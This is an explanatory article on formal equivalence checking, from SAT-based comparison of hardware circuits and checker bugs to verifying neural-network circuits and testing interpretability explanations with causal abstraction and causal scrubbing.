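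Trying every input can sometimes be faster than using a SAT solver. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers ran for 12 hours without proving that the middle output bits of two 16-bit multipliers were equal. Testing all 2^32 input combinations, with many packed into each machine operation, took four minutes. But each extra input bit doubles the number of combinations, so at that rate 40 input bits would take about 17 hours.

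They therefore combined the two approaches, using exhaustive simulation for pairs of signals with dense chains of XORs and a SAT solver for the others. They tested the combination on 50 pairs of equivalent industrial circuits for arithmetic, with an hour for each:

| Method | Pairs proved equivalent |
|---|---|
| Decision diagrams for the whole miter | 23 |
| Standard SAT sweeping | 25 |
| A SAT solver for the whole miter | 26 |
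| Sweeping with SAT and exhaustive simulation | 45 |

Standard sweeping did no better than giving the solver the whole miter, probably because a few hard pairs inside each circuit blocked progress on the rest. In one miter with 12,499 gates, simulation found 113 candidate pairs, and removing repeated structures left 48. The SAT solver failed on only ten of those, but that was enough to prevent a complete proof.

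Another approach recovers the shared structure that sweeping needs. *ReVEAL* (2025) infers the arrangement of a multiplier's adders, selects an already verified template with the same arrangement, and compares the multiplier with it. *RTLREX* (2026) puts an intermediate design between the original design and a dissimilar one. The intermediate design shares most of its gates with the original, so a standard check can prove those two equivalent. It also contains explicit additions, which allow an arithmetic proof that it matches the other design.

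Computer algebra avoids some of the work with individual bits. A full adder with inputs x, y and z, sum s and carry c always satisfies

2c + s = x + y + z

A program can use such equations to replace groups of gates with arithmetic, then check that the weighted sum of a multiplier's output bits equals the product of its inputs. This method uses information that a list of clauses obscures.

*A Version Space Approach for Digital Circuit Analysis* (2026) considers equivalence checking of circuits without memory settled as an engineering task, thanks to SAT sweeping and computer algebra. That seems reasonable for most designs, but hard cases remain. Chen and colleagues' sequential program failed on five of its 50 pairs, even though the largest miter had fewer than 25,000 gates. Better solvers of the usual kind may also have limits. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (October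 2026) concerns the equation (x·y)·z = x·(y·z) and resolution, the proof system that underlies most SAT solvers.

### Registers and impossible inputs

A miter compares the outputs of two combinational circuits given the same inputs, but most chips also have registers. If the registers in the two designs match one for one, a checker can cut both designs at the registers. It treats the stored values as extra inputs and the next values as extra outputs, then checks the remaining logic with a miter. If matching registers start with equal values and the check passes, the two designs always produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

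Equivalent circuits sometimes hold different values in their registers. One parity circuit might store p, which starts at 0 and changes to p XOR x at each tick, while another stores q, which starts at 1 and changes to q XOR x. The first outputs p and the second outputs NOT q. At the start, q equals NOT p, and if this is true before a tick it is also true afterwards, because (NOT p) XOR x = NOT (p XOR x). The outputs therefore always agree. Finding a relation like this can be difficult when synthesis has moved logic from one side of a register to the other.

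A simpler method is to unroll both designs by copying their logic once for each of k ticks. The resulting circuits are acyclic, but comparing them proves agreement for only those k ticks. That is enough for a calculation that both designs always finish within k ticks, even if one takes longer than the other.

Equivalence may also depend on which inputs can occur. XOR and OR differ only when both inputs are 1. If the surrounding circuit never supplies that input, an engineer can add the clause (¬a ∨ ¬b) to the miter. The clause excludes the only counterexample, so the solver proves the circuits equivalent. CIRCT's *Formal Verification Tooling* gives a similar example, in which an "assume" statement restricts an accumulator's input to even numbers.

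Inputs for which a circuit's output does not matter are called don't-cares. They give synthesis software more freedom, but the resulting proof relies on the assumption that those outputs don't matter, and a wrong assumption can hide a real bug. If two assumptions contradict each other, the formula is unsatisfiable whatever the circuits do, so any two designs pass.

An internal difference can also be harmless when every input is possible. The carry of a full adder is

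(a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

Replacing XOR with OR changes the second part only when a and b are both 1. The first part is already 1 in that case, so the final outputs are equal on all eight inputs. The two internal signals differ on some inputs, so a checker must not merge them, but it can still prove that the carries agree.

### Can we trust the checker?

A counterexample is easy to verify, because anyone can run both circuits on it. An answer of "unsatisfiable" is harder to trust, because a bug in the solver could have made it miss a solution. Solvers can therefore write out a proof for a separate program to check.

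For the XOR miter, such a proof can derive four short clauses, followed by a contradiction:

1. (¬f ∨ g), from the contradictions in the case f = 1 and g = 0.
2. (f ∨ ¬g), from those in the case f = 0 and g = 1.
3. g, from the first clause and the requirement that f or g is 1.
4. f, from the second clause and g.

Since f and g cannot both be 1, the formula is unsatisfiable. The proof checker only has to confirm that each clause follows from earlier ones, which is much simpler than finding the proof.

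*Happy Ending* (2024), a computer-assisted proof in geometry, describes the usual sequence for checking a solver's result. The solver writes a proof, a fast but unverified program adds hints about which clauses each step uses, and a formally verified program checks the hinted proof. A mistake in the solver or the hint program cannot make an invalid proof pass. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced the format for these hints and showed that verified checking could be almost as fast as unverified checking.

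Checking a solver's proofs makes it possible to use the solver without trusting it. Green and colleagues had a coding agent write a separate SAT solver for each of 189 families of problems. On average, these solvers were 12 times as fast as the best of four past competition winners, or five times as fast with checking time included. A flaw in one of these solvers could waste time, but it could not produce a wrong answer that passed the check.

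However, the proof covers only the formula. A checker can still translate the designs incorrectly and then prove a true statement about the wrong circuits. This is a particular risk when one design is written in a language such as C++, which has complicated rules for converting between number types.

In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues tested three major commercial checkers that compare such programs with register-transfer descriptions. Their tool, Equifuzz, generates random programs with no inputs, so each should always return the same number. It runs the program to find this number, then uses the checker to compare the program with a circuit that outputs the same number. If the checker wrongly reports that the two differ, its counterexample includes the number it calculated for the program. The researchers can then use the checker to compare the program with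 a circuit that outputs this wrong number, and the checker often wrongly reports that they are equivalent.

They found 16 bugs, including nine that made a checker accept designs that were not equivalent. The vendors of two of the tools confirmed 12 bugs, including seven of these more serious ones. The third vendor had not confirmed its four by publication. In one case, a program converted −1 from a number with eight bits before the point and two after it into an 8-bit integer. The stored bits are 11111111.00, so dropping the fraction gives 11111111. The checker instead kept the last eight of the ten bits and accepted 11111100.

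Every bug needed a combination of two or three operations, which may explain why the vendors' own tests had missed them. Pardalos and colleagues say those tests can cover language features individually. The study doesn't show how often such bugs affect real designs, because the test programs were artificial. But engineers use these tools to approve designs for manufacture, and Pardalos and colleagues warn that someone could exploit a bug to get a malicious change approved.

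Verifying the checker would remove many of these risks. Pardalos and colleagues knew of no verified equivalence checker for anything beyond very simple combinational circuits. *Incremental SAT Library Integration Using Abstract Stobjs* describes a machine-checked correctness proof for SAT sweeping, but sweeping is only one part of an equivalence checker.

### Comparing a neural network with its chip

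Equivalence checking can also compare a neural network's code with the hardware that runs it. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this that accepts programs written in PyTorch, a common library for neural networks, as well as C++ programs, register-transfer descriptions and netlists. The tool translates both designs into a shared format, builds a miter and passes the miter to a SAT or SMT solver.

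In one test, Zhu and colleagues compared a netlist with a PyTorch operation, the dot product of two vectors of two 8-bit integers each. With 8-bit outputs, the solver proved the two equivalent. With 32-bit outputs, it found a counterexample, which the researchers traced to the way the hardware extended intermediate values to more bits.

For example, the dot product of (100, 0) and (2, 0) is 200. An 8-bit signed integer can't exceed 127, so a program that stores the product in 8 bits gets −56, while hardware that keeps more bits gets 200. If both output only the last eight bits, they agree, because those bits are the same for 200 and −56.

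This is a very small part of a neural network, and EquivFusion is intended for arithmetic modules, not designs dominated by complicated control logic. Floating-point numbers would add another difficulty, because a chip that adds the same products in a different order can round differently. An exact check would then reject the chip even if the difference rarely affected the network's answers.

The check compares the chip with the model's PyTorch code, which is the specification, so the proof can succeed without anyone knowing why the network has its particular weights or what its neurons represent. The two designs can also use different algorithms. In another test, Zhu and colleagues proved a C++ program for bubble sort equivalent to hardware for bitonic sort, which compares the numbers in a different order and makes many of the comparisons in parallel.

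## Equivalence checks on claimed network circuits

EquivFusion compares a network's code with the hardware that runs it. Testing a claim about what happens inside a network calls for other comparisons. Three are relevant:

| Comparison | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Network and network | Do two sets of weights give the same answers? | A large classifier and a smaller one that imitates it |
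| Network and its own subgraph | Does the circuit behave like the full network when everything outside it is ablated? | GPT-2 small and its 26 indirect-object heads |
| Subgraph and program | Does the circuit compute what the analyst says it computes? | The quote-closing circuit and the rule "repeat the opening quote" |

A complete claim about an interpretability circuit is that the subgraph behaves like the network and that a short program describes the subgraph. Either part can be false while the other is true. But researchers first applied the hardware method to whole networks, starting with those already close to logic gates.

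### Networks made of bits

In a binarised network, every weight and activation is +1 or −1. A neuron multiplies each input by its weight and outputs +1 if the total is at least 0. If we write 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, each multiplication becomes an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs are equal. The neuron then counts how many inputs match their weights and outputs 1 if at least half do. With inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and weights 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, three of the five match, so the neuron outputs 1.

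Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Verification of Binarized Neural Networks via Inter-Neuron Factoring*, turned binarized neural networks into miters and used standard hardware tools to translate the miters into SAT problems. Each miter joined a network to a small circuit that detects an undesirable result, such as high scores for two different classes on the same image, rather than to a second network. For a handwritten-digit classifier with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the solver found an image that scored at least 60% for two digits at once. It also proved that none of the 2^784 possible images scores at least 90% for both.

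The direct translation ran out of memory on networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. Cheng and colleagues made the circuits smaller by reusing computations across neurons. If two neurons in a layer have the same weights on 50 of their inputs, both outputs depend on the number of matches among those 50, so the circuit can compute that number once. With this change, the solver finished every query on the largest network in under ten minutes. The method depends on weights having only two possible values, since two neurons with real-valued weights rarely have any in common.

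Replacing the property circuit with a second network and a row of XOR gates would give an ordinary equivalence check.

### When do two networks count as equivalent?

Most networks output real numbers, so researchers also have to choose what "equivalent" means. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, defined several criteria:

| Criterion | Condition on every allowed input x | If f matches g and g matches h, does f match h? |
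|---|---|---|
| Strict | f(x) = g(x) | Yes |
| Approximate | The distance between f(x) and g(x) is below ε | Not always |
| Top-k order | The k highest outputs are the same, in the same order | Yes |
| Argmax | The highest output is the same | Yes |

Neither approximate equivalence nor argmax equivalence implies the other. The outputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are very close but have different top classes, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) are further apart but have the same top class.

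Hardware engineers can check each step of synthesis separately, because if each netlist is equivalent to the next, the first is equivalent to the last. Stepwise checks are not always enough for networks that only have to match within a tolerance ε, because the errors can add up. If three networks output 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on some input and ε is 1, each network matches the next on that input, but the first doesn't match the third.

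To check two networks, Eleftheriadis and colleagues write both as formulas and ask an SMT solver for an input that violates the chosen criterion. A ReLU unit with input z and output h becomes a choice between two cases:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0)

The solver may have to consider many combinations of these cases, and the method struggled even with small networks. In one experiment, the networks had to detect three or more consecutive 1s among ten bits, which have only 1,024 combinations, few enough for a program to try them all. The solver quickly found that no pair was strictly equivalent, as expected for networks with different architectures. For argmax equivalence, it proved one pair equivalent in about three minutes, found differences in five pairs, and ran out of time on the two largest.

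In another experiment, Eleftheriadis and colleagues compared a digit classifier with a copy in which they had changed one or two of the 7,960 weights. The solver proved approximate equivalence in 30 seconds when one weight had changed, but did not finish within ten minutes when two had.

These failures do not mean that the problem is hard. Suppose one of the changed weights connects a pixel to a hidden neuron and differs by 0.1. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so the neuron's activation changes by at most 0.1, and each output changes by at most 0.1 times the weight connecting the neuron to it. One of the tolerances in the experiment was 10, and an output could change by that much only if the connecting weight were at least 100. If a second weight of this kind also changes, the output changes by at most the sum of the two bounds.

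Specialised neural network verifiers rely on bounds like these. They calculate a range for each neuron, enclose each ReLU between straight lines over that range, and compute how far the outputs can vary. If the result is too loose to settle the question, they split the problem into cases, such as a neuron being on or off, and bound each case separately. Eleftheriadis and colleagues proposed running two networks side by side in such a verifier and also suggested borrowing techniques from the equivalence checking of digital circuits.

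### A miter with a tolerance

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* runs a network side by side with one of its own circuits. Its "siamese encoding" combines the full network G with a copy of the circuit C, in which every activation outside C has a fixed value α. Both receive the same input z. The verifier then tries to prove that, for every z in a chosen region,

|f_C(z | complement = α) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ

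This has the same structure as a miter, except that subtraction replaces the XOR gate and the outputs may differ by up to δ.

An equivalence check can catch an error that a test on a single input misses. In the counting network for XOR, ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1), suppose the claimed circuit is the first hidden unit, with the second fixed at 0. On the input (0, 1), the circuit and the network both output 1, so testing that input finds no error. But if each input can vary by up to ε, a + b can reach 1 + 2ε, where the second unit outputs 2ε and the circuit is wrong by 4ε. With δ = 0.1, the claim is provable for ε = 0.02 and false for ε = 0.05, where the input (0.05, 1.05) is a counterexample.

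A second version of the encoding covers the choice of ablation value. The circuit receives a fixed input x, the full network receives a varying input z, and the circuit takes its missing activations from the full network. The verifier must prove that the circuit's output stays within δ of f_G(x) for every z in the region. In the XOR example, if x is (0, 1) and z varies by up to 0.02 around it, the second unit supplies a value between 0 and 0.04, so the circuit outputs between 0.92 and 1. The guarantee covers a range of ablation values instead of one, although the analyst still chooses the range.

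To find circuits, the method uses greedy pruning, with a proof by the verifier as the faithfulness test. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* compares this with the same search using ordinary tests on sample images. Each circuit has to explain the network's output on three images, and the region contains every image in which no pixel differs from one of those three by more than ε. The table gives averages for the guarantee over inputs:

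| Task | Parts of the network | Size of sampled circuits | Sampled circuits that are robust | Time for sampling | Size of verified circuits | Time for verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
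| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

The verified circuits are all robust by construction, so the failure rate of the sampled circuits is more informative. On MNIST, about four in five sampled circuits exceeded the tolerance somewhere in the region, although no pixel value could change by more than 0.01.

The results for ablation values are similar:

| Task | Robust circuits, found with zero ablation | Robust circuits, found with mean ablation | Size with zero ablation | Size of verified circuits | Time for verification |
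|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 20.0 | 17.0 | 715 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 65.1 | 65.6 | 5,408 s |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 32.6 | 34.3 | 2,907 s |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 5.8 | 5.4 | 176 s |

These percentages exclude circuits whose final check timed out, which happened in 1% to 5% of cases for the guarantee over inputs but in 31% for ablation values on CIFAR-10.

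The comparison is somewhat unfair to sampling because the sampling method tested each circuit only on the three original images, never on altered copies, so it could not detect these failures. Testing random or adversarial changes might have caught many of them with much less computation, though without a proof. The results also depend on the measure of success. A circuit failed on MNIST if the correct digit's logit was off by more than 2, which doesn't necessarily change the answer. When another experiment required only that the correct digit keep at least half its lead over the runner-up, the sampled circuits had about five neurons, and 73% of them were robust.

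A guarantee over a larger region can require a circuit that includes almost the whole network, and such a circuit is faithful but explains little. When ε rose from 0.01 to 0.05 on MNIST, the verified circuits grew from 15.8 neurons to 28.8 out of 31, and none of the sampled circuits was robust.

The extra parts can also have a different role from the rest. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, the verified circuit had one more first-layer filter than the sampled circuit. This filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the adversarial change was, so it may keep the output stable under small changes rather than help recognise the bird.

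### Comparing a circuit with a program

Even a verified subgraph is only a set of neurons or filters. Someone still has to say what it computes, and a solver can test that statement if it takes the form of a program. *Symbolic Circuit Distillation* (2026), a project that the independent researcher Neel Somani announced in January, tries to automate both steps:

1. Take a small circuit and train a ReLU network, the surrogate, to reproduce its answers on a limited set of inputs.
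2. Search for a short Python program that gives the same answers, using templates such as counters, toggles, threshold detectors and small state machines.
3. Use an SMT solver to prove that the program and the surrogate agree on every input in the set, or to find one on which they differ.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reports results for two circuits derived from Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers, one for quotes and one for brackets. Both programs matched every example used to choose them. The solver then proved the bracket program correct for its whole set of inputs, but found a counterexample to the quote program, the three tokens `! " !`. On this input, the program output a double quote, while the circuit and the surrogate output a single quote.

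The program's answer looks like the sensible one, since the only quotation mark in the input is double. In hardware, engineers usually use a reference design to decide which of two circuits is wrong. But this program is supposed to describe the network, including its mistakes, so the program has to change. The counterexample rules out only the templates in the search, so a program of another kind might still match the circuit.

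The proof compares the program with the surrogate, so it applies to the original circuit only if the surrogate matches the circuit on every input. If researchers establish that match by trying every input, they could instead compare the program with the circuit directly on the same inputs. If there are too many inputs to try, the solver may still handle the surrogate, but the surrogate's match to the circuit remains unproven. Somani accepts that this method is weaker than encoding the circuit itself, and recommends it for testing a hypothesis or when changing the model is undesirable.

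Other work compares a network's internal steps with those of a program. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes axioms that a program should satisfy to count as an interpretation of a network, and applies them to a transformer trained to solve 2-SAT, an easy special case of SAT. Lu et al. (2026) start from a program that adds 1 to a binary number in three stages. They use interventions to test whether a trained transformer contains each of the program's operations, which gives causal evidence instead of a solver's proof.

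### Changing the transformer to suit the solver

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* also encodes circuits without a surrogate, but only in transformers that Somani modified for the purpose. Three parts of an ordinary transformer are hard to encode. Softmax uses exponentials, which most SMT solvers can't handle. Attention multiplies queries by keys, and then attention weights by values, so if the input is unknown, the formula contains products of unknowns. Layer normalisation divides by a standard deviation, which involves a square root.

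Somani replaces softmax with sparsemax, which turns scores into weights using only straight-line pieces. For the scores 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives weights of about 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. Sparsemax subtracts the same number from every score and sets negative results to 0, choosing the number so that the weights add to 1. For these scores it subtracts 0.25, giving weights of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. For the MLPs, Somani uses LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to 0.

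Sparsemax doesn't remove the products of queries and keys, so Somani replaces some attention heads with "program heads", which choose where to attend by a fixed rule based on token identities and positions. A program head still has trained weights for reading a value from the chosen position and writing it to the residual stream.

Somani first designed a piecewise-linear substitute for normalisation, but it made some robustness proofs fail. In a retrained version of a small model, the verifier returned "unknown" for half of the inputs to each task, although nobody had found an input on which the model was fragile. Removing normalisation worked better. Somani gradually replaced the standard deviations with constants during extra training, then merged the constants into the neighbouring weights.

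In a model about the size of GPT-2 small, these changes raised the loss on web text slightly, from 3.134 for an ordinary model to 3.197 with sparsemax and LeakyReLU. Removing normalisation raised it to 3.206. Program heads came later and affected only a few heads.

Somani checks four claims about a circuit:

| Claim | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the program choose the same token on every listed input |
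| Edge necessity | Deleting any one edge changes the choice on at least one input |
| Invariance | Inputs that differ only in irrelevant content lead to the same choice |
| Robustness | Small changes to the final residual vector never change the choice |

"Choose" refers only to the candidate tokens for the task, such as the two kinds of closing quote. The full model might give some other token a higher probability.

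The first test used a model with about 8,000 parameters and a vocabulary of 32 tokens. The model had to close a quotation or choose between a square and a curly closing bracket, and each task had 128 possible inputs. The solver verified all four claims for a quote circuit with three edges and a bracket circuit with six. Somani points out that running the circuits on all 128 inputs is enough to establish equivalence. A solver is more useful for robustness, which concerns infinitely many possible vectors.

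### A three-edge circuit at GPT-2 scale

The larger model was much harder. Somani first tried to find exact circuits in it by pruning with zero ablation, and tested each selected circuit once on new prompts. In each of the first two rounds, the quote circuit was right on all 256 new prompts, but the bracket circuit was right on 247 in the first round and 255 in the second. In the third round, a quote circuit with 17 edges was right on 511 of 512. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but only because it kept all 144 attention heads and 340 edges.

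A circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 will pass a test of 256 random prompts about 61% of the time. A perfect score on a few hundred prompts is therefore weak evidence that a circuit is exact. The two tasks call for the same simple algorithm, finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so their different results suggest that the model spreads one behaviour across more of its parts than the other.

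Somani then changed the goal from finding an exact circuit to building one. The new domain was a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half needing each kind of quote, and included the prompts from the third round's test. Somani replaced both attention heads in the selected circuit with program heads.

After retraining of the whole model, it eventually answered every prompt correctly, but the program heads were not responsible, because removing both changed none of its answers. The model already had another way to find most of the answers before Somani changed anything, since it still answered 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts correctly without the two original heads.

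The final version trained only the weights through which the program heads read and write. These weights have no effect without the program heads, so training them cannot create a new way around the program. After training, the model answered all 1,280 prompts correctly. Another round of pruning showed that one program head was unnecessary, which left three edges: from the token embeddings to the first MLP, from that MLP to the remaining program head, and from that head to the output. Gao and colleagues' quote circuit has the same broad structure.

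All four claims held for this circuit on the whole list. Deleting any one edge made the answers wrong on all 640 prompts of one type. The full check took 67 seconds, with no measurable time spent on solver search, because fixing the prompt determines which positions the program head attends to and the sign of every LeakyReLU unit. The check then reduces to arithmetic with exact fractions.

The robustness check needs only a formula. Let m be the correct token's lead over the other candidate, and let u be the difference between the weights that turn the final residual vector into their two logits. If each number in the vector changes by at most ε, the lead shrinks by at most ε·Σ|u_i|. The choice is therefore safe when

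m > ε·Σ|u_i|

For example, if u is (2, −1, 0.5) and the lead is 0.07, the choice is safe for any ε below 0.02. Across the 1,280 prompts, the smallest such limit was about 0.015. The result covers only changes made after the last MLP and attention head, not changes to the prompt or to earlier activations.

This proof applies to a circuit that Somani built, not to one that training produced. The modified model still gives 1,256 correct answers with both program heads removed, so it can get most of its correct answers without the verified circuit. Somani states both limits. The work provides a model with one part that has a proven description, and evidence that ordinary pruning did not produce one.

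Somani, the paper's only author, posted the first version in May 2026 and revised it in July. No independent replication appears to have been published, but the code, test protocols and results for each prompt are public, so others could repeat the checks. Somani compared the fast method with a slower exact encoding, and the two agreed on all eight prompts tested.

### Small domains and larger models

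Each of these proofs covers a limited set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 ten-token prompts, and Somani's list contains 1,280. Such a list resembles a don't-care assumption in hardware, but a language model has no surrounding circuit to keep other inputs out, and its users can type anything. Somani reports that a solver found a mistake on a three-token input outside the list.

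A continuous region contains infinitely many inputs but can still be very small. The verified MNIST circuits cover only inputs very close to three images, not the digit "3" in general. A proof about every picture of a 3 would need a precise definition of which pictures count as a 3, and deciding that is the task the network was trained to do.

Verifying circuits also takes longer than verifying one network. The MNIST search needed 31 proofs, one for each neuron, which took about 20 seconds each on average. The CIFAR-10 search took an average of about 41 seconds for each of 72 filters. A search over the 144 heads of GPT-2 small would need only a few times as many proofs, but each would involve a far larger network with softmax and layer normalisation.

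Training models to have simpler circuits could help, and Somani suggests weight-sparse training as a next step. But Gao and colleagues report difficulty scaling such models beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping them interpretable.

Another response is to accept an argument weaker than a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* discusses arguments that assume there is no hidden pattern until someone points one out. For instance, treating the decimal digits of π as random gives an estimate that a tenth of them are 0. For a circuit, an analyst might treat the effects of the ablated components as independent noise and estimate how often they would change the answer. The estimate would have to change if someone found that the effects were correlated. A proof can't be overturned in this way, but it has to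 rule out every possible pattern, including ones that probably don't exist.

### When proofs about real numbers fail on a computer

Most neural network verifiers treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers round them. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which rounding breaks a simple theorem. The SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286.

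The cause is the addition in the denominator. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 2^(−20) apart, and the second input is 15 + 3·2^(−20). Adding 1 takes it past 16, where the spacing doubles. The exact sum, 16 + 3·2^(−20), lies halfway between two 32-bit numbers, and the computer rounds it up to 16 + 4·2^(−20). This makes the denominator slightly too large and the quotient too small.

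Such errors are tiny, but Manino and colleagues cite research showing that they can invalidate many of the safety proofs that neural network verifiers produce. An alternative is to verify the program that runs the network, using tools that model rounding exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools were right in 11% of cases and wrong in 3%. They reached no verdict in most of the rest, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which such tools could not prove that different matrix multiplication algorithms were equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

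A safety margin is often more practical. If a proof about real numbers shows that the correct token leads by more than rounding could remove, the computer will choose the same token. Somani's proof uses exact fractions, so it does not describe the running model bit for bit. But rounding would have to move at least one number in the final residual vector by about 0.015 to change any of the 1,280 answers through that vector. In Somani's tests, the candidate logits from the exact calculation and the running model differed by at most about 10^(−8).

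## Why an equivalent circuit can be the wrong explanation

Two circuits can give the same outputs without working in the same way. The two small ReLU networks for XOR are an example:

Counting network: ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

Inhibiting network: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

They agree on all four pairs of bits, so an equivalence check on bits passes, but at a = b = ½ they give 1 and 0. Removing the second hidden unit also damages them in different ways:

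| a | b | XOR | Counting network without its second unit | Inhibiting network without its second unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Someone who knows only that a network computes XOR on bits can't predict any of these differences. A lookup table with four rows would pass the same check. On bits, the table describes fairly well how the inhibiting network works, because each hidden unit fires on exactly one of the two rows where the answer is 1. But it describes the counting network poorly, because that network adds the bits and then corrects the total.

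### Why chip designers rarely have this problem

A chip designer's specification is the reference design, so any netlist that matches its function is acceptable. Designers check speed and power separately.

Most of what a language model does has no independent specification. Nobody has a formula for a good summary of an article, so the only complete description of the model's behaviour is the model itself. Even when a specification exists, as it does for XOR, an interpretability researcher usually wants to know which implementation the network uses. Knowing this could help predict what the network will do on unusual inputs or after someone edits it.

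Researchers have therefore proposed tests that also compare internal steps. In hardware, matching internal signals only make it easier to prove that two circuits are equivalent, whereas in interpretability researchers also claim that the internal steps match.

### Swapping values between inputs

Causal abstraction requires an explanation to predict the effects of interventions as well as the outputs. *Causal Abstraction* presents it as a common theory of activation patching, causal scrubbing and circuit analysis. The analyst writes the explanation as a small model with named variables and matches each variable to the part of the network that carries it, which is called an alignment. Changing a variable in the explanation should have the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

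We can try this on the XOR networks with the explanation

P = a OR b, Q = a AND b, output = P AND NOT Q

Suppose the input is (0, 0), but we replace P with its value on (1, 1). P is then 1 and Q is 0, so the explanation predicts an output of 1. In the counting network, the first hidden unit carries P. Its value on (1, 1) is 2, so the output becomes 2. This agrees with the prediction if we count any output of at least ½ as 1. Under the same rule, every other swap of P or Q also gives the predicted output.

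In the inhibiting network, both hidden units output 0 on (0, 0) and on (1, 1), so swapping hidden values between these two inputs leaves the output at 0. The explanation is therefore wrong for this hidden layer, whichever units the analyst assigns to P.

The result of such a test depends on which alignments the analyst tries. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* points out that researchers who test the wrong ones may miss a structure that exists. Allowing too many alignments is also a problem, because a complicated alignment can do the computation itself. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a proof that, under mild assumptions, the test becomes trivial if every possible alignment is allowed.

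### Wrong explanations that pass

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by randomly swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. If the explanation is right, the swaps should leave the network's behaviour unchanged. For example, if a node supposedly records only whether a number is above 3, replacing its activation on 5 with its activation on 8 should make no difference.

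Scheurer and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, tested the method on small computations whose workings they knew. One computation added four digits in a fixed order, and they compared 24 explanations of it, one for each possible order. The correct explanation had an error of 0. Swapping the first two digits also gave an error of 0, because the computation adds them to each other first. For the other orders, the error grew with the number of wrong intermediate sums.

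Some wrong explanations also passed the test. In one case, a computation that compared the reciprocals of two positive numbers was explained as comparing the numbers directly. Two inputs with the same x also have the same 1/x, so swapping values between them has no effect, and the test could not distinguish the two computations.

An explanation that treats sorting as a single step will pass causal scrubbing whether the network uses quicksort or mergesort. According to a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the test can distinguish them if the explanation divides the algorithm into several steps.

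Causal scrubbing can even accept an explanation that predicts different outputs from the model's. Suppose a model should compute the XOR of two bits but returns the first bit, so it is wrong on half of the inputs. Someone claims that it returns the second bit. The test keeps the second bit and replaces the first at random, which makes the model better on some inputs and worse on others. The average error is still ½, so the false claim passes. Scheurer and colleagues found the same problem in a model that did better than chance, and recommend looking at the error on each input instead of only the average.

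An explanation can also name the wrong cause when two inputs always occur together. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* considers a model whose output depends on x₁ but not on x₂, in a setting where the two are always equal. An explanation that names x₂ as the cause can satisfy a formal definition of causal abstraction, but it fails when x₁ and x₂ differ. One reply is that the explanation should state its condition, x₁ = x₂, much as a hardware proof states which inputs can occur. According to the post, the explanation would then make correct predictions but still name the wrong cause. That seems right if the aim is to describe the mechanism, although stating the condition warns users where the explanation may fail.

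### Matching each step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* compares a network with a program step by step. Its tests need one function that translates activations into the program's symbols and another that translates symbols back into activations. They cover four requirements:

| | One step at a time | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| The program's internal values match the network's | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
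| The network's output survives when the program takes over | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Each requirement has to hold on all but a small share of inputs. The right-hand column is necessary because small errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 20%.

Palumbo and colleagues, who proposed these requirements, applied them to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT. Each problem was a formula such as

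(x₀ OR x₁) AND (x₁ OR NOT x₂)

but with ten clauses and up to five variables. The model had to say whether any assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true. It was right on 99.76% of test formulas, so an exact equivalence check against a correct 2-SAT solver would fail. That doesn't prevent a good explanation of how the model works.

The first layer gathers the two parts of each clause at one position. The second layer seems to use brute force. Five variables have 32 possible assignments, and 34 hidden neurons respond to formulas that particular assignments satisfy. If any one of these neurons is strongly active, the model answers "satisfiable". Much faster algorithms for 2-SAT exist, but brute force is feasible with so few variables.

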